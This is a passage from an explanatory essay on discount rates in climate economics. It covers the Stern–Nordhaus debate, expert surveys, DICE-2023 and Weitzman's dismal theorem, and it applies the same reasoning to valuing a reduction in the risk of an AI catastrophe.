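Broome's reply, as Kelleher and Wagner report it, is that people in a democracy not only vote but also try to change each other's minds. An economist who publishes an argument for a near-zero δ is trying to persuade people, who remain free to reject it. This clears Stern's team of the charge of acting like colonial governors. It is a weaker defense of an official who writes a near-zero δ into the rules for public projects without debate.

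Market returns don't represent the public very well either. A wealthy investor influences them far more than a family with no savings does, and children have almost no influence. In *Ethics of the Discount Rate in the Stern Review*, Wilfred Beckerman and Cameron Hepburn (2007) warn against leaving the rate to elites or philosopher kings, but they also think that market rates have limited moral significance.

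Kelleher and Wagner raise a problem for keeping moral reasoning out of the calculation. The Ramsey formula comes from adding up wellbeing at different dates, which economists can justify only by assuming certain axioms. One common set of axioms rules out nearly every case in which what people consume at one date affects how much they value consumption at another. Most people violate this routinely, as when they get used to a better diet and then miss it. Economists accept the axioms because they seem reasonable, not because they were derived from observed behavior. If moral reasoning can choose the formula, Nordhaus and Weitzman need to explain why it can't also choose δ.

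Kelleher and Wagner think an analysis could justifiably use moral argument for the formula and observed behaviour for δ, because ethics may itself require us to respect people's preferences, just as it requires us to respect election results. But they say such an analysis can only inform a policy decision, and economists shouldn't present it as a recommendation, the way a doctor prescribes treatment. They also criticise Stern for concluding that his Review's calculation clearly warranted "prompt and strong action", even though he acknowledged that it left out rights and the fairness of the process.

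Weitzman later moved towards the other side. Kelleher and Wagner note that in a 2012 paper he defended setting δ at zero.

### How much would Stern's planner save?

Another objection to Stern's values is that almost nobody lives by them. Weitzman tested this by imagining a family that plans for all its descendants and earns a constant return r. The calculation has four steps:

1. The family has wealth W, which includes the value of its future earnings. Its income is rW.
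2. It saves a share s of that income, so its wealth and its consumption both grow at g = sr.
3. The plan is the best one available only if it satisfies the Ramsey formula, so r = δ + ηsr.
4. Solving for the share saved gives

s = (r − δ) / (ηr)

If δ is zero and η is 1, s is 100% whatever the return, so the family saves everything and consumes nothing. Weitzman considered this a reduction to absurdity. Dasgupta reached almost the same result for a whole society. With Stern's δ of 0.1% and an unlimited supply of safe projects that pay 4%, people should save 97.5% of their income. A family with an income of $50,000 would live on $1,250 in the first year, and its consumption would take about 95 years to reach $50,000.

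The formula also shows which of Stern's values causes the trouble. With the return held at 4%, it gives:

| δ | η | Share of income saved |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 | 97.5% |
| 1.5% | 1 | 62.5% |
| 0.1% | 2 | 49% |
| 1.5% | 2 | 31% |
| 0.1% | 3 | 32.5% |

Raising η to 2 lowers saving more than raising δ to Nordhaus's 1.5% does. With η = 3, an almost perfectly impartial family saves about as much as one with Nordhaus's values. The savings objection is therefore mainly about Stern's low η. Dasgupta drew this conclusion and argued for a higher η, while Nordhaus used the objection to support a higher δ.

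Dietz and colleagues replied that the result depends on leaving out technical progress. A planner who cares about the future has to save nearly everything if saving is the only way to get richer, but the economist Brad DeLong showed on his blog that much less saving is enough if technology raises incomes anyway.

A rough calculation shows how much less. Suppose technology raises incomes by Stern's 1.3% a year, owners of capital receive 30% of all income, and people have accumulated so much capital that its return has fallen to Stern's 1.4%. The capital stock is then worth about 21 years' income (0.30 ÷ 0.014). Making it grow by 1.3% a year takes about 28% of income, which is high but far below 97.5%.

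Quiggin answered Dasgupta more directly. An unlimited supply of safe projects returning 4% can't exist, because safe bonds would then pay 4% too, and they actually paid between 1% and 2% after inflation.

Technical progress removes the absurdity but only part of the objection. A capital stock worth 21 years' income is several times larger than that of any real economy. Wherever returns are well above 1.4%, Stern's planner would want people to save more than they do, and to invest in factories and schools as well as clean energy. So anyone who accepts Stern's values must believe that the world saves too little in general. A defender of impartiality can accept this, just as many people accept that the rich give too little to the poor. This conclusion counts against Stern only if the amount people save is good evidence of how much they ought to save.

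### Which market return?

Nordhaus's approach is to match the discount rate to a market return, but returns differ between assets. Over the long run, US government bonds have returned about 1% a year after inflation and US shares about 7%. Stern's values fit the bond return quite well. Quiggin points out that when consumption grows by 1% to 2% a year, δ = 0 and η = 1 give a discount rate of 1% to 2%, and safe bonds were paying about 2% when he wrote. Dietz and colleagues mention that British investors had recently bought 50-year inflation-linked government bonds that paid only 0.4%.

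Nordhaus wanted the discount rate to match the higher return on capital. Whether this is right depends on whether a project pays off mostly in good economic times. Investors demand a high return from shares because shares do badly when the economy does badly, which is when people most need the money. They accept a low return from bonds because bonds pay in bad times too. A climate project should be discounted at a rate close to the return on shares if it pays off most when the economy is thriving, and at a rate closer to the return on bonds if its payoff has little to do with the economy.

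Most climate models assume that warming destroys a percentage of output, so preventing it is worth more when the world is richer. This assumption implies discounting the benefits at the return on shares, 7%. Weitzman thought modellers had adopted it largely because it was convenient. Damage to farms, coastlines and wild places may have little to do with progress in computing or medicine. If the payoff from climate policy is halfway between growing with the economy and being unrelated to it, the correct rate for a benefit a century away is 1.7%, much closer to Stern's 1.4% than to 7%. Weitzman used the halfway assumption, which he didn't defend as true, to show that someone who relies entirely on market data could end up close to Stern.

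A further difficulty is that the standard theory can't explain why the returns on shares and bonds differ so much. When growth varies randomly around an average g, with standard deviation σ, the theory predicts:

safe return = δ + ηg − ½η²σ²

extra return on shares = ησ²

The last term in the formula lowers the safe return because uncertainty makes people want to save. With δ = 2%, η = 2, g = 2% and σ = 2%, the theory predicts a safe return of 5.9% and an extra return on shares of about 0.1%. The observed figures are about 1% and 6%. Economists call these mismatches the *risk-free rate puzzle* and the *equity premium puzzle*, and by 2007 thousands of papers had failed to produce an agreed solution.

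Weitzman then did what the descriptive approach seems to require, and worked out which δ and η would match the observed returns. To get an extra return of 6% on shares, η has to be 0.06 ÷ 0.0004 = 150. Putting that into the formula for the safe return gives

1% = δ + 300% − 450%

so δ is 151% a year. With these values, wellbeing next year would count for only 22% as much as wellbeing today, and an extra dollar would be worth less than a millionth as much to someone 10% richer. "One does not know whether to laugh or to cry", he wrote, at what a climate model would recommend with these values.

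No one proposes using these numbers, but they show that economists can't simply read δ and η from markets, even with two observed returns instead of one. Nordhaus chose to match the return on capital and ignore the return on bonds, a decision he couldn't derive from market data. Quiggin thought the decision was defensible but implausible, since most explanations of the equity premium treat it as an unusually large reward for bearing risk, which has little to do with how people value the future. In *Ethics, Equity and the Economics of Climate Change*, Stern (2013) later blamed errors in the discounting debate partly on economists who overlooked such problems with market information. The numbers don't show that Stern's own values were right, however, and Weitzman found those values unconvincing as a basis for such strong advice.

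When δ is chosen to match market returns, it depends on the choice of η, as Nordhaus's own model shows. His earlier version, built with Joseph Boyer, set δ at 3%. Quiggin inferred that they wanted η = 1 to simplify the mathematics and a return of at least 4%, which required a high δ. By 2007 Nordhaus had doubled η to 2 and halved δ to 1.5%. This raised the weight on the wellbeing of someone a century away from 5% to 22%, although he had chosen both pairs of values to match market returns.

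This matters most for a catastrophe, where the analyst needs δ itself, not only r. A δ left over after fitting a market return is a poor measure of how much anyone thinks future people should count.

### Favouring people close to us

Most people care more about their own children than about strangers, and few moral theories forbid it. Beckerman and Hepburn criticise the Stern Review for ignoring *agent-relative ethics*, the view that what someone ought to do depends partly on their relationship to the people affected. They trace this tradition to David Hume and think it is closer than strict impartiality to what most people believe about future generations. They also think it supports a positive δ.

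Partiality is a better argument for a positive δ than impatience, because it concerns how people treat each other and doesn't require us to think that a death in 2150 is less bad than a death today. Greaves separates the question of which outcomes are better from the question of what a particular person ought to do. A parent may spend money on a holiday for their child while accepting that the same money would do more good if given to charity. Similarly, the present generation might admit that Stern's policy would produce the better world and still claim permission to keep some of the money it would require.

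Yet a constant δ is an odd way to express this kind of partiality. We might reasonably care less about our great-grandchildren than about our children, but our ties to people born in 2500 are hardly weaker than our ties to people born in 2300. At δ = 1.5%, the people born in 2500 count for only a twentieth as much. Partiality towards family would more plausibly produce a weight that falls over a few generations and then levels off.

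It would also give unequal weight to people alive today. Quiggin points out that most of us care less about foreigners than about our fellow citizens, and less about our fellow citizens than about our relatives. But when we decide as a political community, we normally give every member equal weight. Oddly, δ gives full weight to every stranger alive now but reduced weight to our own grandchildren.

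Harming strangers is also different from not helping them. Being allowed to buy our child a holiday instead of giving to charity doesn't obviously mean we may flood someone else's house. Greenhouse gas emissions look more like the flood, and so does releasing a dangerous technology. Beckerman and Hepburn give a good reason to doubt that governments must demand unlimited sacrifices for the distant future, but a weaker one for discounting the harm that present people do to future people.

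### Different questions, different rates

Kelleher argues that some of the people in this dispute aren't disagreeing, because they are trying to answer different questions. He distinguishes five approaches:

| Question | How to choose the rate | Kelleher's view |
|---|---|---|
| Would ordinary investment produce more than this project? | Use market returns | Rejects it, because returns leave out side effects |
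| Could the people who gain compensate those who lose? | Use market returns | Rejects it, because the test itself is faulty |
| Which future do people now alive prefer? | Infer it from their behaviour | Coherent, but doesn't tell us what we owe to others |
| Which future contains the most value? | Argue about what makes a world better | Coherent |
| Which future should we choose once justice and rights count too? | Argue about everything that matters morally | Coherent |

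The compensation question comes from a standard test in cost-benefit analysis. A policy passes if the winners could fully compensate the losers and still be better off, whether or not any payment is made. If a project costs people today $100 and would give people in 2107 $1,000, applying the test means converting the $1,000 to its value today at market rates, because any payment between the two groups would be made through investments that earn those rates.

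Kelleher, following the economists Lawrence Goulder and Roberton Williams, suspects that Nordhaus was really asking this question. In the fiscal experiment, Nordhaus stressed that his emissions cuts could leave everyone at least as well off. If he had wanted his model to identify the best future overall, its result would look strange. Kelleher cites an analysis by David von Below and colleagues, which found that the consumption path the model ranks highest gives more to early generations and less to later ones than doing nothing about the climate would, at least into the twenty-third century.

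The evidence that Nordhaus relied on the compensation test is suggestive at best, but the US government certainly did. In 2010 the working group that set its official social cost of carbon used the test to justify market discount rates. Kelleher thinks the test should have disappeared long ago. Compensation that nobody pays doesn't help the losers, and in some cases both a change and its reversal pass the test.

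He thinks the last three questions in the table are compatible, and that one person could reasonably use a different rate for each. Weitzman's remark about apples and oranges makes sense as a demand to find out what people now alive prefer, while Stern's equal treatment of generations makes sense as part of an answer about which future is best, so neither refutes the other.

What we owe to future people and what people now alive are willing to do for them are separate questions. Distinguishing them clears up some confusion, but it doesn't end the dispute, because a government has to choose one carbon price and so has to decide which question matters more. Stern and Nordhaus both advised governments, and they disagreed about which question should determine that advice.

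### Two ways to value a safer AI

Analysts can also use either ethics or people's choices to value a reduction in the risk of an AI catastrophe. An impartial planner asks how much wellbeing the catastrophe would destroy, whoever would have enjoyed it. A descriptive analyst infers how much people now alive would pay to avoid it from the choices they make. Estimates that use the value of a statistical life are descriptive, because they start from what people give up to reduce their own risk of death.

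The two answers can differ greatly even when everyone agrees about the risk. Suppose a catastrophe leaves the number of people unchanged but makes every life worse by the same amount each year, forever. Suppose also that people alive today have 40 years left on average and care only about themselves. With Stern's δ, the planner's total loss is about 25 times the loss to people now alive. With Nordhaus's δ it is about twice as large, because a δ of 1.5% gives the next 40 years nearly half the weight of all future wellbeing. Real people also care about their descendants, which would raise the descriptive figure by an amount nobody has measured well.

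If one analyst values a safety programme at $400 billion and another at $10 trillion, both may have calculated correctly. A reader needs to know whether each figure describes what the public would pay or what an impartial planner should pay. The lower figure is a good guide to how much a government could spend with its taxpayers' support, but it isn't evidence that spending more would be a mistake.

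Markets are even less useful for setting a discount rate for AI catastrophe than for climate change. Kelleher and Wagner note that no asset has payoffs quite like those of climate policy, and an asset that pays out after an AI catastrophe is even harder to imagine. Investors price bonds and shares on the expectation that they will be alive to collect the returns.

Nordhaus's complaint about elites applies to AI in two ways. A government that taxes people heavily to benefit people in the year 3000 acts on values the taxpayers may not share. A company also acts on values others may not share when it exposes everyone to a chance of catastrophe because its leaders think the benefits justify the risk. Most of the people who would bear that risk have never had the chance to say how much money they would accept to bear it.

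## Did economists ever settle the dispute?

Economists never agreed on δ, but most specialists came to accept a consumption discount rate of about 2% for safe, long-term projects. That is much closer to Stern's 1.4% than to Nordhaus's 5.5%. One argument for a low rate works even for someone who can't decide between Stern and Nordhaus.

### Averaging over an uncertain rate

Suppose Stern and his critics are equally likely to be right, so that r is either 1.4% or 6%. Weitzman pointed out in his 2007 review that we should average the discount factors, not the discount rates, so it would be a mistake to use the midpoint of 3.7%.

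The flood example shows why. Preventing a loss of 100 units in a century is worth 24.7 units today at a discount rate of 1.4%, and 0.25 at 6%. If the two rates are equally likely to be right, the average value is about 12.5 units. A single rate of 2.1% gives that value, whereas 3.7%, the average of the two rates, gives only 2.5.

In general, if each possible rate rᵢ has probability pᵢ, the effective rate for a benefit t years away is

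r(t) = −ln(Σ pᵢ e^(−rᵢt)) / t

With even odds of 1.4% and 6%, it falls steadily as the horizon gets longer:

| Years ahead | Effective rate | Share of the average value that comes from the 1.4% case |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.7% | 51% |
| 10 | 3.4% | 61% |
| 50 | 2.6% | 91% |
| 100 | 2.1% | 99% |
| 500 | 1.5% | almost 100% |

If the true rate is 6%, a benefit in the distant future is worth almost nothing today, so that case adds almost nothing to the average. Nearly all the value comes from the possibility that the rate is low. The further away the benefit is, the closer the effective rate gets to the lowest rate that has any chance of being right, and the less the odds matter. Someone who gives Stern only a one-in-ten chance of being right should use about 3.6% for a benefit 100 years away and 1.9% for one 500 years away.

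This works only if the unknown rate lasts. If r switched at random between 1.4% and 6% every year, the high and low years would average out, and the effective rate would stay at about 3.7% however far ahead we looked. Growth does seem to have long good and bad spells, and *Discounting and Climate Policy* (van der Ploeg, 2020), a survey of the field, lists this as one of the reasons for a declining rate. Another is that nature's services will probably grow more slowly than the rest of the economy, so they should become more valuable relative to other goods.

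### The same uncertainty, the opposite answer

The French economist Christian Gollier noticed that an equally natural calculation leads to the opposite conclusion. He converted the present cost into its future value instead of discounting the future benefit to the present, as Weitzman had.

A dollar invested for a century becomes about $4 at 1.4% and $403 at 6%, or $204 on average. By Gollier's calculation, a project that costs a dollar today has to return at least that average, which implies a discount rate of 5.3%. By Weitzman's calculation, a return of just over $8 would be enough. As the horizon lengthens, Gollier's rate rises towards the highest possible rate, while Weitzman's falls towards the lowest.

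Gollier and Weitzman resolved this "Weitzman–Gollier puzzle" together in *How Should the Distant Future Be Discounted When Discount Rates Are Uncertain?* (2009), which showed that the methods agree once the analyst accounts for how much an extra dollar matters in each case. The $204 is an average of dollars that go to people with very different wealth. Suppose η = 1 and people save as much as the Ramsey formula recommends. After a century of 6% returns, they are about a hundred times as rich as they would be after a century of 1.4% returns, and an extra dollar does them a hundredth as much good. If we give the $4 a hundred times the weight of the $403, the average falls from $204 to $8, which is the amount Weitzman's method requires.

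With other values of η, the probabilities also need adjusting, because people who expect different returns consume different amounts today. The effective rate still falls towards the lowest possible rate.

Some economists still objected that nobody should accept a project paying 2% while the market offers more for the same risk, which is Nordhaus's opportunity-cost argument. The resolution also assumes that people save the right amount for whichever rate turns out to be true, and actual saving doesn't fit the Ramsey formula well. But the resolution does remove the contradiction, and it gives analysts who are unsure about future returns a good reason to use a lower rate for 2200 than for 2050.

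A harder problem is that the method treats r as an unknown fact. Future growth is such a fact. But if two people disagree about r because one thinks later generations should count for less, waiting will not reveal which of them had the right δ. We could still average their discount factors, but this would divide influence between moral views, and someone would have to decide how much each view gets.

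### Asking the specialists

In 2014, Drupp, Freeman and colleagues surveyed economists' views on discounting for *Discounting disentangled* (2018). They contacted 627 people who had published on the subject in leading economics journals since 2000. Respondents imagined advising an international organisation on public projects whose effects last for generations. They recommended a discount rate, gave a range they would be comfortable with, and provided separate figures for δ, η, growth and the safe interest rate, all as global averages over more than a century.

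Of those approached, 185 gave numbers, recommending rates from 0% to 10%, with a median of 2% and a mean of 2.3%. The ranges they would accept overlapped far more than the single rates they recommended. A rate of 2% was acceptable to 77% of respondents, and 92% would accept some rate between 1% and 3%. Stern's 1.4% was acceptable to 58%, and the 4.5% that Nordhaus used in 2008 was acceptable to 31%. Weitzman's similar survey of more than 2,000 economists, published in 2001, found a median of 3%.

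The low response rate is a concern because people with strong views may have been more likely to reply. Drupp and colleagues later followed up with a random sample of those who hadn't answered. The 13 who recommended a rate averaged 2.0%, so the low response rate probably didn't distort the result much.

There was no such agreement on δ. The most common answer was zero, and 38% of respondents chose 0.1% or less, as Stern had. But the median was 0.5%, the mean was 1.1%, and the highest answer was 8%. Drupp and colleagues could not confirm the "broad consensus" for a δ of zero or nearly zero that the IPCC had reported in 2014.

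We also can't infer an agreed δ from the experts' 2%, because most of them didn't use the Ramsey formula to reach their rates. When Drupp and colleagues put each person's own δ, η and growth forecast into the formula, the result matched that person's recommended rate in only 36 cases. On average the formula gave 3.5%, more than a percentage point above what the experts recommended. Many respondents said they had lowered their rate because growth was uncertain or because nature would become scarcer.

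### Philosophers reach the same number

Economists have no special training in what we owe to future people, so the same team later put the same questions to philosophers. Nesje, Drupp and colleagues (2023), in *Philosophers and economists agree on climate policy paths but for different reasons*, identified 46 philosophers who had published on discounting. Of these, 29 replied, but only 15 gave any numbers, and some questions got just ten answers. Many of the other respondents objected to reducing a question of justice to a formula.

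The philosophers who recommended a rate averaged 2.27%, the same as the economists to two decimal places. With 11 answers, so close a match is partly luck. All but one of these philosophers would accept 2%.

They got there differently. The median philosopher had a much lower δ than the median economist, and a higher η. When consumption per person grows at 1.7% a year, the economists' average forecast, the two differences cancel exactly:

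| | δ | η | r at 1.7% growth | Weight of wellbeing a century away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median philosopher | 0.075% | 1.25 | 2.2% | 93% |
| Median economist | 0.5% | 1 | 2.2% | 61% |
| Economists' mean δ, with η chosen to give the same r | 1.1% | 0.65 | 2.2% | 33% |

Nesje and colleagues ran the first two pairs through an updated version of DICE. The social cost of carbon in 2020 was $219 per ton of carbon dioxide with the philosophers' values and $227 with the economists', and warming by 2100 was nearly identical. A government setting a carbon price would therefore arrive at about the same figure using either group's values.

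But the two sets of values agree only while growth stays near 1.7%. If growth stopped, the median philosopher would discount goods at 0.075% and the median economist at 0.5%. Individual answers also varied a lot, and no philosopher in the survey chose both of the philosophers' median values. Three chose η = 2 and δ = 0, which means they didn't discount anyone for being born later. With 1.7% growth, their r is 3.4%. Their values put the carbon cost in 2020 at $112, about half the median economist's figure.

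### How far Nordhaus moved

Nordhaus kept revising DICE until shortly before his death. He built the last major version, DICE-2023, with the economist Lint Barrage, and they described it in *Policies, projections, and the social cost of carbon* (Barrage and Nordhaus, 2024).

| | 2007 version | DICE-2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Consumption discount rate, near term | about 5.5% | 4.5% |
| Best carbon price, per ton of carbon dioxide | about $9.50 in 2015 | $50 in 2020 |

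The best policy still tightens emissions cuts gradually, but faster than before. It cuts emissions by 39% in 2050 and 84% in 2100, and limits warming in 2100 to 2.6 °C, compared with 3.6 °C under current policies.

Inflation, the later date and the lower discount rate each account for part of the fivefold rise in the price. In DICE-2023, lowering a constant discount rate from 5% to 4% raises the social cost of carbon in 2020 from $32 to $49. Much of the remainder comes from other changes to the model. Since the 2016 version alone, Barrage and Nordhaus had nearly doubled their estimate of damage, to 3.1% of world output at 3 °C of warming. That figure includes one percentage point for climate tipping points and half a point as their own allowance for effects that nobody has measured properly. They also changed the model's carbon cycle so that land and oceans absorb a smaller share of emissions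 as cumulative emissions grow.

Nordhaus lowered his discount rate for reasons that had little to do with Stern's. A draft of *Policies, Projections, and the Social Cost of Carbon* (Barrage and Nordhaus, 2023) cut δ from 1.5% to 1% because market interest rates had fallen. That raised the weight on the wellbeing of someone a century away from 22% to 37%, though nobody had offered a new argument about what we owe that person. Nordhaus remained committed to fitting models to evidence. *Bill Nordhaus (1941-2026)* (Decker, 2026), an assessment written just after his death, begins with a 1973 review in which Nordhaus attacked a well-known model of resource depletion for making no attempt to use data.

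The published version changed the method again. It starts from a safe return of 2% a year and adds a premium for risk. Shares and other risky investments earn about 5 percentage points more than safe ones, and Barrage and Nordhaus assume that climate policy carries half of that risk, which gives a discount rate of 2% + 0.5 × 5% = 4.5%.

By the end, Nordhaus was using the same safe rate that most of the surveyed experts accepted. Drupp and colleagues had asked about safe payoffs, or risky payoffs converted into safe amounts of equal value. Some of the apparent gap between 2% and 4.5% is therefore a disagreement about how risky the benefits of climate policy are, which neither survey was designed to settle.

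Even if economists agreed on the level of risk, the dispute wouldn't be settled. In 2007 Weitzman made the same halfway assumption about risk as Barrage and Nordhaus, but he averaged discount factors instead of discount rates. Applied to their figures of 2% and 7%, his method also gives a rate that starts at 4.5%, but the rate falls to 2.7% for a benefit a century away. The rate in DICE-2023 also declines because the model allows for uncertain growth, but with η = 1 this lowers the rate by only about half a percentage point after a century.

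The choice of discount rate still has a large effect on policy. At a constant 2%, DICE-2023 puts the social cost of carbon in 2020 at $176. *Comprehensive evidence implies a higher social cost of CO2* uses a different model with a near-term rate of 2% and arrives at a close figure, $185. The US Environmental Protection Agency also used a near-term rate of 2% in its 2022 draft estimates. In DICE-2023, using 2% instead of 4% changes the carbon price more than tripling the damage from warming does. Most of the old gap between models has gone, and the remaining differences are largely due to the discount rate.

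### Stern's different complaint

Stern, meanwhile, had lost interest in finding better numbers for models like DICE. In *The economics of immense risk, urgent action and radical change* (2022), he, Joseph Stiglitz and Charlotte Taylor argued that such models rest on flawed foundations because a model built around steady growth and modest damage cannot represent extreme risks or the economic upheaval that avoiding them would require. They wanted economists to start from the need to keep warming within safe limits and study how best to get to net-zero emissions.

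Barrage and Nordhaus concede some of this. They warn that their damage estimates aren't suited to warming above 4 °C and may miss damage that sets in suddenly past some threshold. Stern and his co-authors worried most about those outcomes.

But someone still has to choose the limit, and the models are useful for this. In DICE-2023, keeping warming below 2 °C leaves the world about $12 trillion worse off than the best policy, in present value. That is about 0.2% of the present value of all future consumption, which looks like a reasonable price for insurance against damage that the model leaves out. Barrage and Nordhaus judged a 1.5 °C limit infeasible, because emissions would have to fall almost to zero within five years, and the carbon price in that run is over $3,500 a ton. Both results assume that every country takes part and that policies work perfectly, so the real costs would be higher.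 People who reject cost-benefit analysis as a way to pick the best temperature can still use it to see that a 1.5 °C limit would cost far more than a 2 °C one.

### What 2% means for an AI catastrophe

An analyst can expect most specialists to accept a safe rate of about 2% for valuing a small benefit in 2100, in a world that keeps growing. The same rate doesn't suit an AI catastrophe, because the experts were recommending it for public projects. If a loss would change the growth path as much as extinction would, the analyst needs δ instead, and survey answers for δ range from 0% to 8%.

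The choice of δ matters a great deal even among people who agree about r. The median economist and the median philosopher would have recommended almost the same carbon price, but they differ on δ, at 0.5% and 0.075% respectively. Suppose wellbeing would stay constant forever unless humanity went extinct. The whole future is then worth 200 years of present wellbeing to the economist (1 ÷ 0.005) and about 1,300 years to the philosopher. If a safety measure must cut the probability of extinction by 1 in 1,000 to break even for the economist, it needs to cut it by only about 1 in 6,700 for the philosopher.

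Taking δ from the surveys also risks double counting. One economist told Nesje and colleagues that δ should be about 0.2% to allow for catastrophe, and a philosopher thought it reasonable to include existential risk in the discount rate. An analyst who uses figures like these and then subtracts a separate extinction hazard counts the same danger twice.

DICE-2023 is no safer as a source. Barrage and Nordhaus add their risk premium to the rate at which the model discounts wellbeing, which is convenient for pricing carbon. But they take the premium from the returns on shares, and at 2.5% a year it alone would cut the weight of a life a century from now to 8%.

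The surveys don't settle η for a catastrophe either. Another philosopher set η at zero for wrongful harm to future generations, such as harm from climate change, and at 1.5 for everything else. With η at zero, a lost unit of consumption counts the same whether the person losing it is rich or poor, so economic growth is no reason to discount future losses. On that view, the value of preventing an AI catastrophe depends partly on whether the people who build AI would be wronging later generations or only failing to benefit them.

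## Can catastrophic tails matter more than the discount rate?

Weitzman thought Stern's δ and η were both too low, but he suspected that Stern might be right about the policy. Economists on both sides were mostly arguing about the likely damage from warming, while Weitzman thought the strongest argument for deep emissions cuts was the small chance of a far worse disaster.

### Insurance against ruin

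When warming is mild, people can offset the damage with air conditioners and sea walls, which ordinary investment will help pay for. Cutting emissions is then one more way to move consumption from the present to the future, which economists call *consumption smoothing*, and the discount rate determines whether it's a good one. But it's hard to see how anything saved today could replace a collapsed biosphere.

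Most homeowners pay more in fire insurance premiums than they ever get back, and this is sensible because money is worth far more to a family whose house has just burned down. Weitzman proposed thinking of climate policy as such a premium, and suggested that the dispute between Stern and his critics might be about "tails vs. middle".

The Stern Review warns repeatedly about melting ice sheets and runaway warming, but standard economic models could not easily represent these risks. Weitzman also suspected that Stern's team had therefore, in effect, picked a δ and an η that made the discount rate low enough to produce the urgency they already felt.

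The precautions he recommended in 2007 were modest. Governments would tighten emissions limits gradually, pay for research into early signs of disaster, and study emergency measures such as putting reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. They could wait ten or twenty years before deciding whether to make drastic cuts.

### Two curves with the same middle

*Climate sensitivity* is the eventual warming from doubling the carbon dioxide in the air. In 2007 the IPCC gave a best estimate of 3 °C and a likely range of 2 to 4.5 °C, and said it could not exclude much higher values. Weitzman (2011), in *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, fitted two standard probability curves to these figures. Both give a 50% chance of exceeding 3 °C and a 15% chance of exceeding 4.5 °C.

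| Chance that sensitivity exceeds | 4.5 °C | 6 °C | 10 °C | 12 °C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fat tail (Pareto curve) | 15% | 6% | 1.4% | 0.8% |
| Thin tail (normal curve) | 15% | 2% | 1 in 1.4 million | 1 in 3 billion |

At 10 °C the fat-tailed curve gives a probability 20,000 times as high as the thin-tailed one. Observations of ordinary warming can't easily show which curve is right, because the two differ most where there are no observations.

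There is a physical reason to expect a long upper tail. Warming sets off feedbacks, such as the loss of reflective ice, that cause more warming. If f is the combined strength of these feedbacks, then

climate sensitivity = 1.2 °C ÷ (1 − f)

A feedback factor f of 0.83 gives about 7 °C of warming and an f of 0.88 gives 10 °C, so a small error in f produces a large error in estimated warming. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2009) added 0.067 to f for the greenhouse gases that warming soils and permafrost would release, which raised 7 °C to 11.5 °C and 10 °C to 22.6 °C. He put the chance of more than 10 °C at 5% and the chance of more than 20 °C at 1%, and called these "unbelievably crude ballpark estimates".

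### The dismal theorem

The 2009 paper also gave a general argument, which doesn't depend on climate physics, that fat tails are hard to avoid when people don't know how uncertain they should be. Weitzman called the result the *dismal theorem*. In outline:

1. There are two periods, the present and a future about two centuries away. Consumption per person is 1 today and C in the future. Let Y be the logarithm of C, so Y = 0 means that nothing has changed and Y = −5 means that people have less than 1% of what they have now.
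2. An extra unit of consumption in the future adds C^(−η) to wellbeing, which is the same as e^(−ηY). The value today of one extra unit, guaranteed to arrive, is the average of this over all possible futures, marked down by δ.
3. Suppose Y follows a normal curve, and everyone knows its mean and its spread, s. Very low values of Y are then so improbable that the average is finite.
4. Now suppose that nobody knows s. People have to estimate it from n observations and whatever they believed beforehand, which Weitzman represents with a number k. Their forecast is a mixture of many normal curves, some narrow and some wide. Far from the middle, almost all the probability comes from the wide ones.
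5. This mixture has a fat tail. As Y falls, its probability shrinks only like a power of Y, roughly |Y|^−(n+k), while the value of an extra unit grows exponentially. The exponential eventually wins, so the average has no upper limit.

Suppose η = 2 and n + k = 10. As Y goes from −10 to −20, the probability falls by a factor of about a thousand, while the value of an extra unit rises by a factor of about 485 million. With more observations, the probability falls faster, so Y must be lower before the exponential rise in value outweighs that fall, but no finite number of observations prevents this.

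Strictly, the theorem concerns the value of one guaranteed unit of future consumption, which Weitzman used to indicate how costly the uncertainty is. If that value is infinite, it stays infinite whether it is multiplied by Stern's discount factor or Nordhaus's, and in this sense the tail matters more than the discount rate.

The infinity, though, comes from outcomes in which consumption is far too low for anyone to survive. At Y = −20, for example, people would be living on two billionths of today's consumption. The model needs a floor on consumption to give a usable answer.

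### Putting a price on ruin

Weitzman based the floor on the *value of a statistical life* (VSL), the amount people pay for a small cut in their risk of death, divided by the size of the cut. His version, λ, applies the same measure to a whole society facing ruin, in multiples of consumption per person. Estimates for individuals suggested a λ of about 100. Weitzman thought λ for civilisation, or for life on Earth, was presumably much higher, and used 1,000 as an example.

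With η = 2, the wellbeing of someone who consumes C is

U(C) = 1 + λ − 1/C

This equals λ at today's consumption of 1 and falls to zero when C is 1/(1 + λ). That level of consumption, which Weitzman treats as death, is about 1% of today's at λ = 100 and about 0.1% at λ = 1,000.

Suppose there is a probability q of ruin, and people can remove it by giving up a share x of their consumption. The most they should pay is the x that leaves them as well off as if they had kept the money and taken the risk:

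1 + λ − 1/(1 − x) = (1 − q)λ

Solving for x gives

**x = qλ / (1 + qλ)**

If q is 0.5% and λ is 1,000, then qλ is 5 and x is 5/6, or 83% of consumption, which is the figure in Weitzman's paper. If λ is 100 instead, x is 33%.

These percentages are less extreme than they look. The estimates behind λ = 100 compare the value of a life with one year's consumption, so it's natural to read x as a share of one year's consumption, paid once.

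The 83% also leaves out discounting. If the ruin is 200 years away, its weight has to be multiplied by e^(−200δ). Growth makes almost no difference here, because wellbeing in this model can never exceed λ + 1, however rich people become. The most worth paying today is then:

| | δ = 0.1% | δ = 1.5% |
|---|---|---|
| λ = 1,000 | 80% | 20% |
| λ = 100 | 29% | 2.4% |

So δ still matters a great deal once someone has settled on a probability. Moving from Stern's δ to Nordhaus's lowers the weight on the ruin by a factor of 16, more than cutting λ to a tenth would. *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks* (Millner, 2013) reports a similar result from the economist Larry Karp, who found that the best policy in a simple two-outcome model was about as sensitive to δ as to the probability of catastrophe. The tail clearly matters more than δ only when nobody knows the probability, as with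 the two climate curves that differ by a factor of 20,000.

### How special are the conditions?

Nordhaus accepted the mathematics but doubted that its conditions often hold. In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), he looked for evidence on tails by examining income per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. Income per person fell by more than half in about 1.1% of the ten-year periods, and wars and oil prices caused most of the worst cases.

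Nordhaus then estimated that the chance of income falling below a fraction c of its former level shrinks roughly as c^4.2. With η = 2, the value of an extra unit of consumption grows only as 1/c² as c falls. This is slower than the probability shrinks, so the expected value stays finite. He concluded that the tails found in economic history are not fat enough for the theorem to apply.

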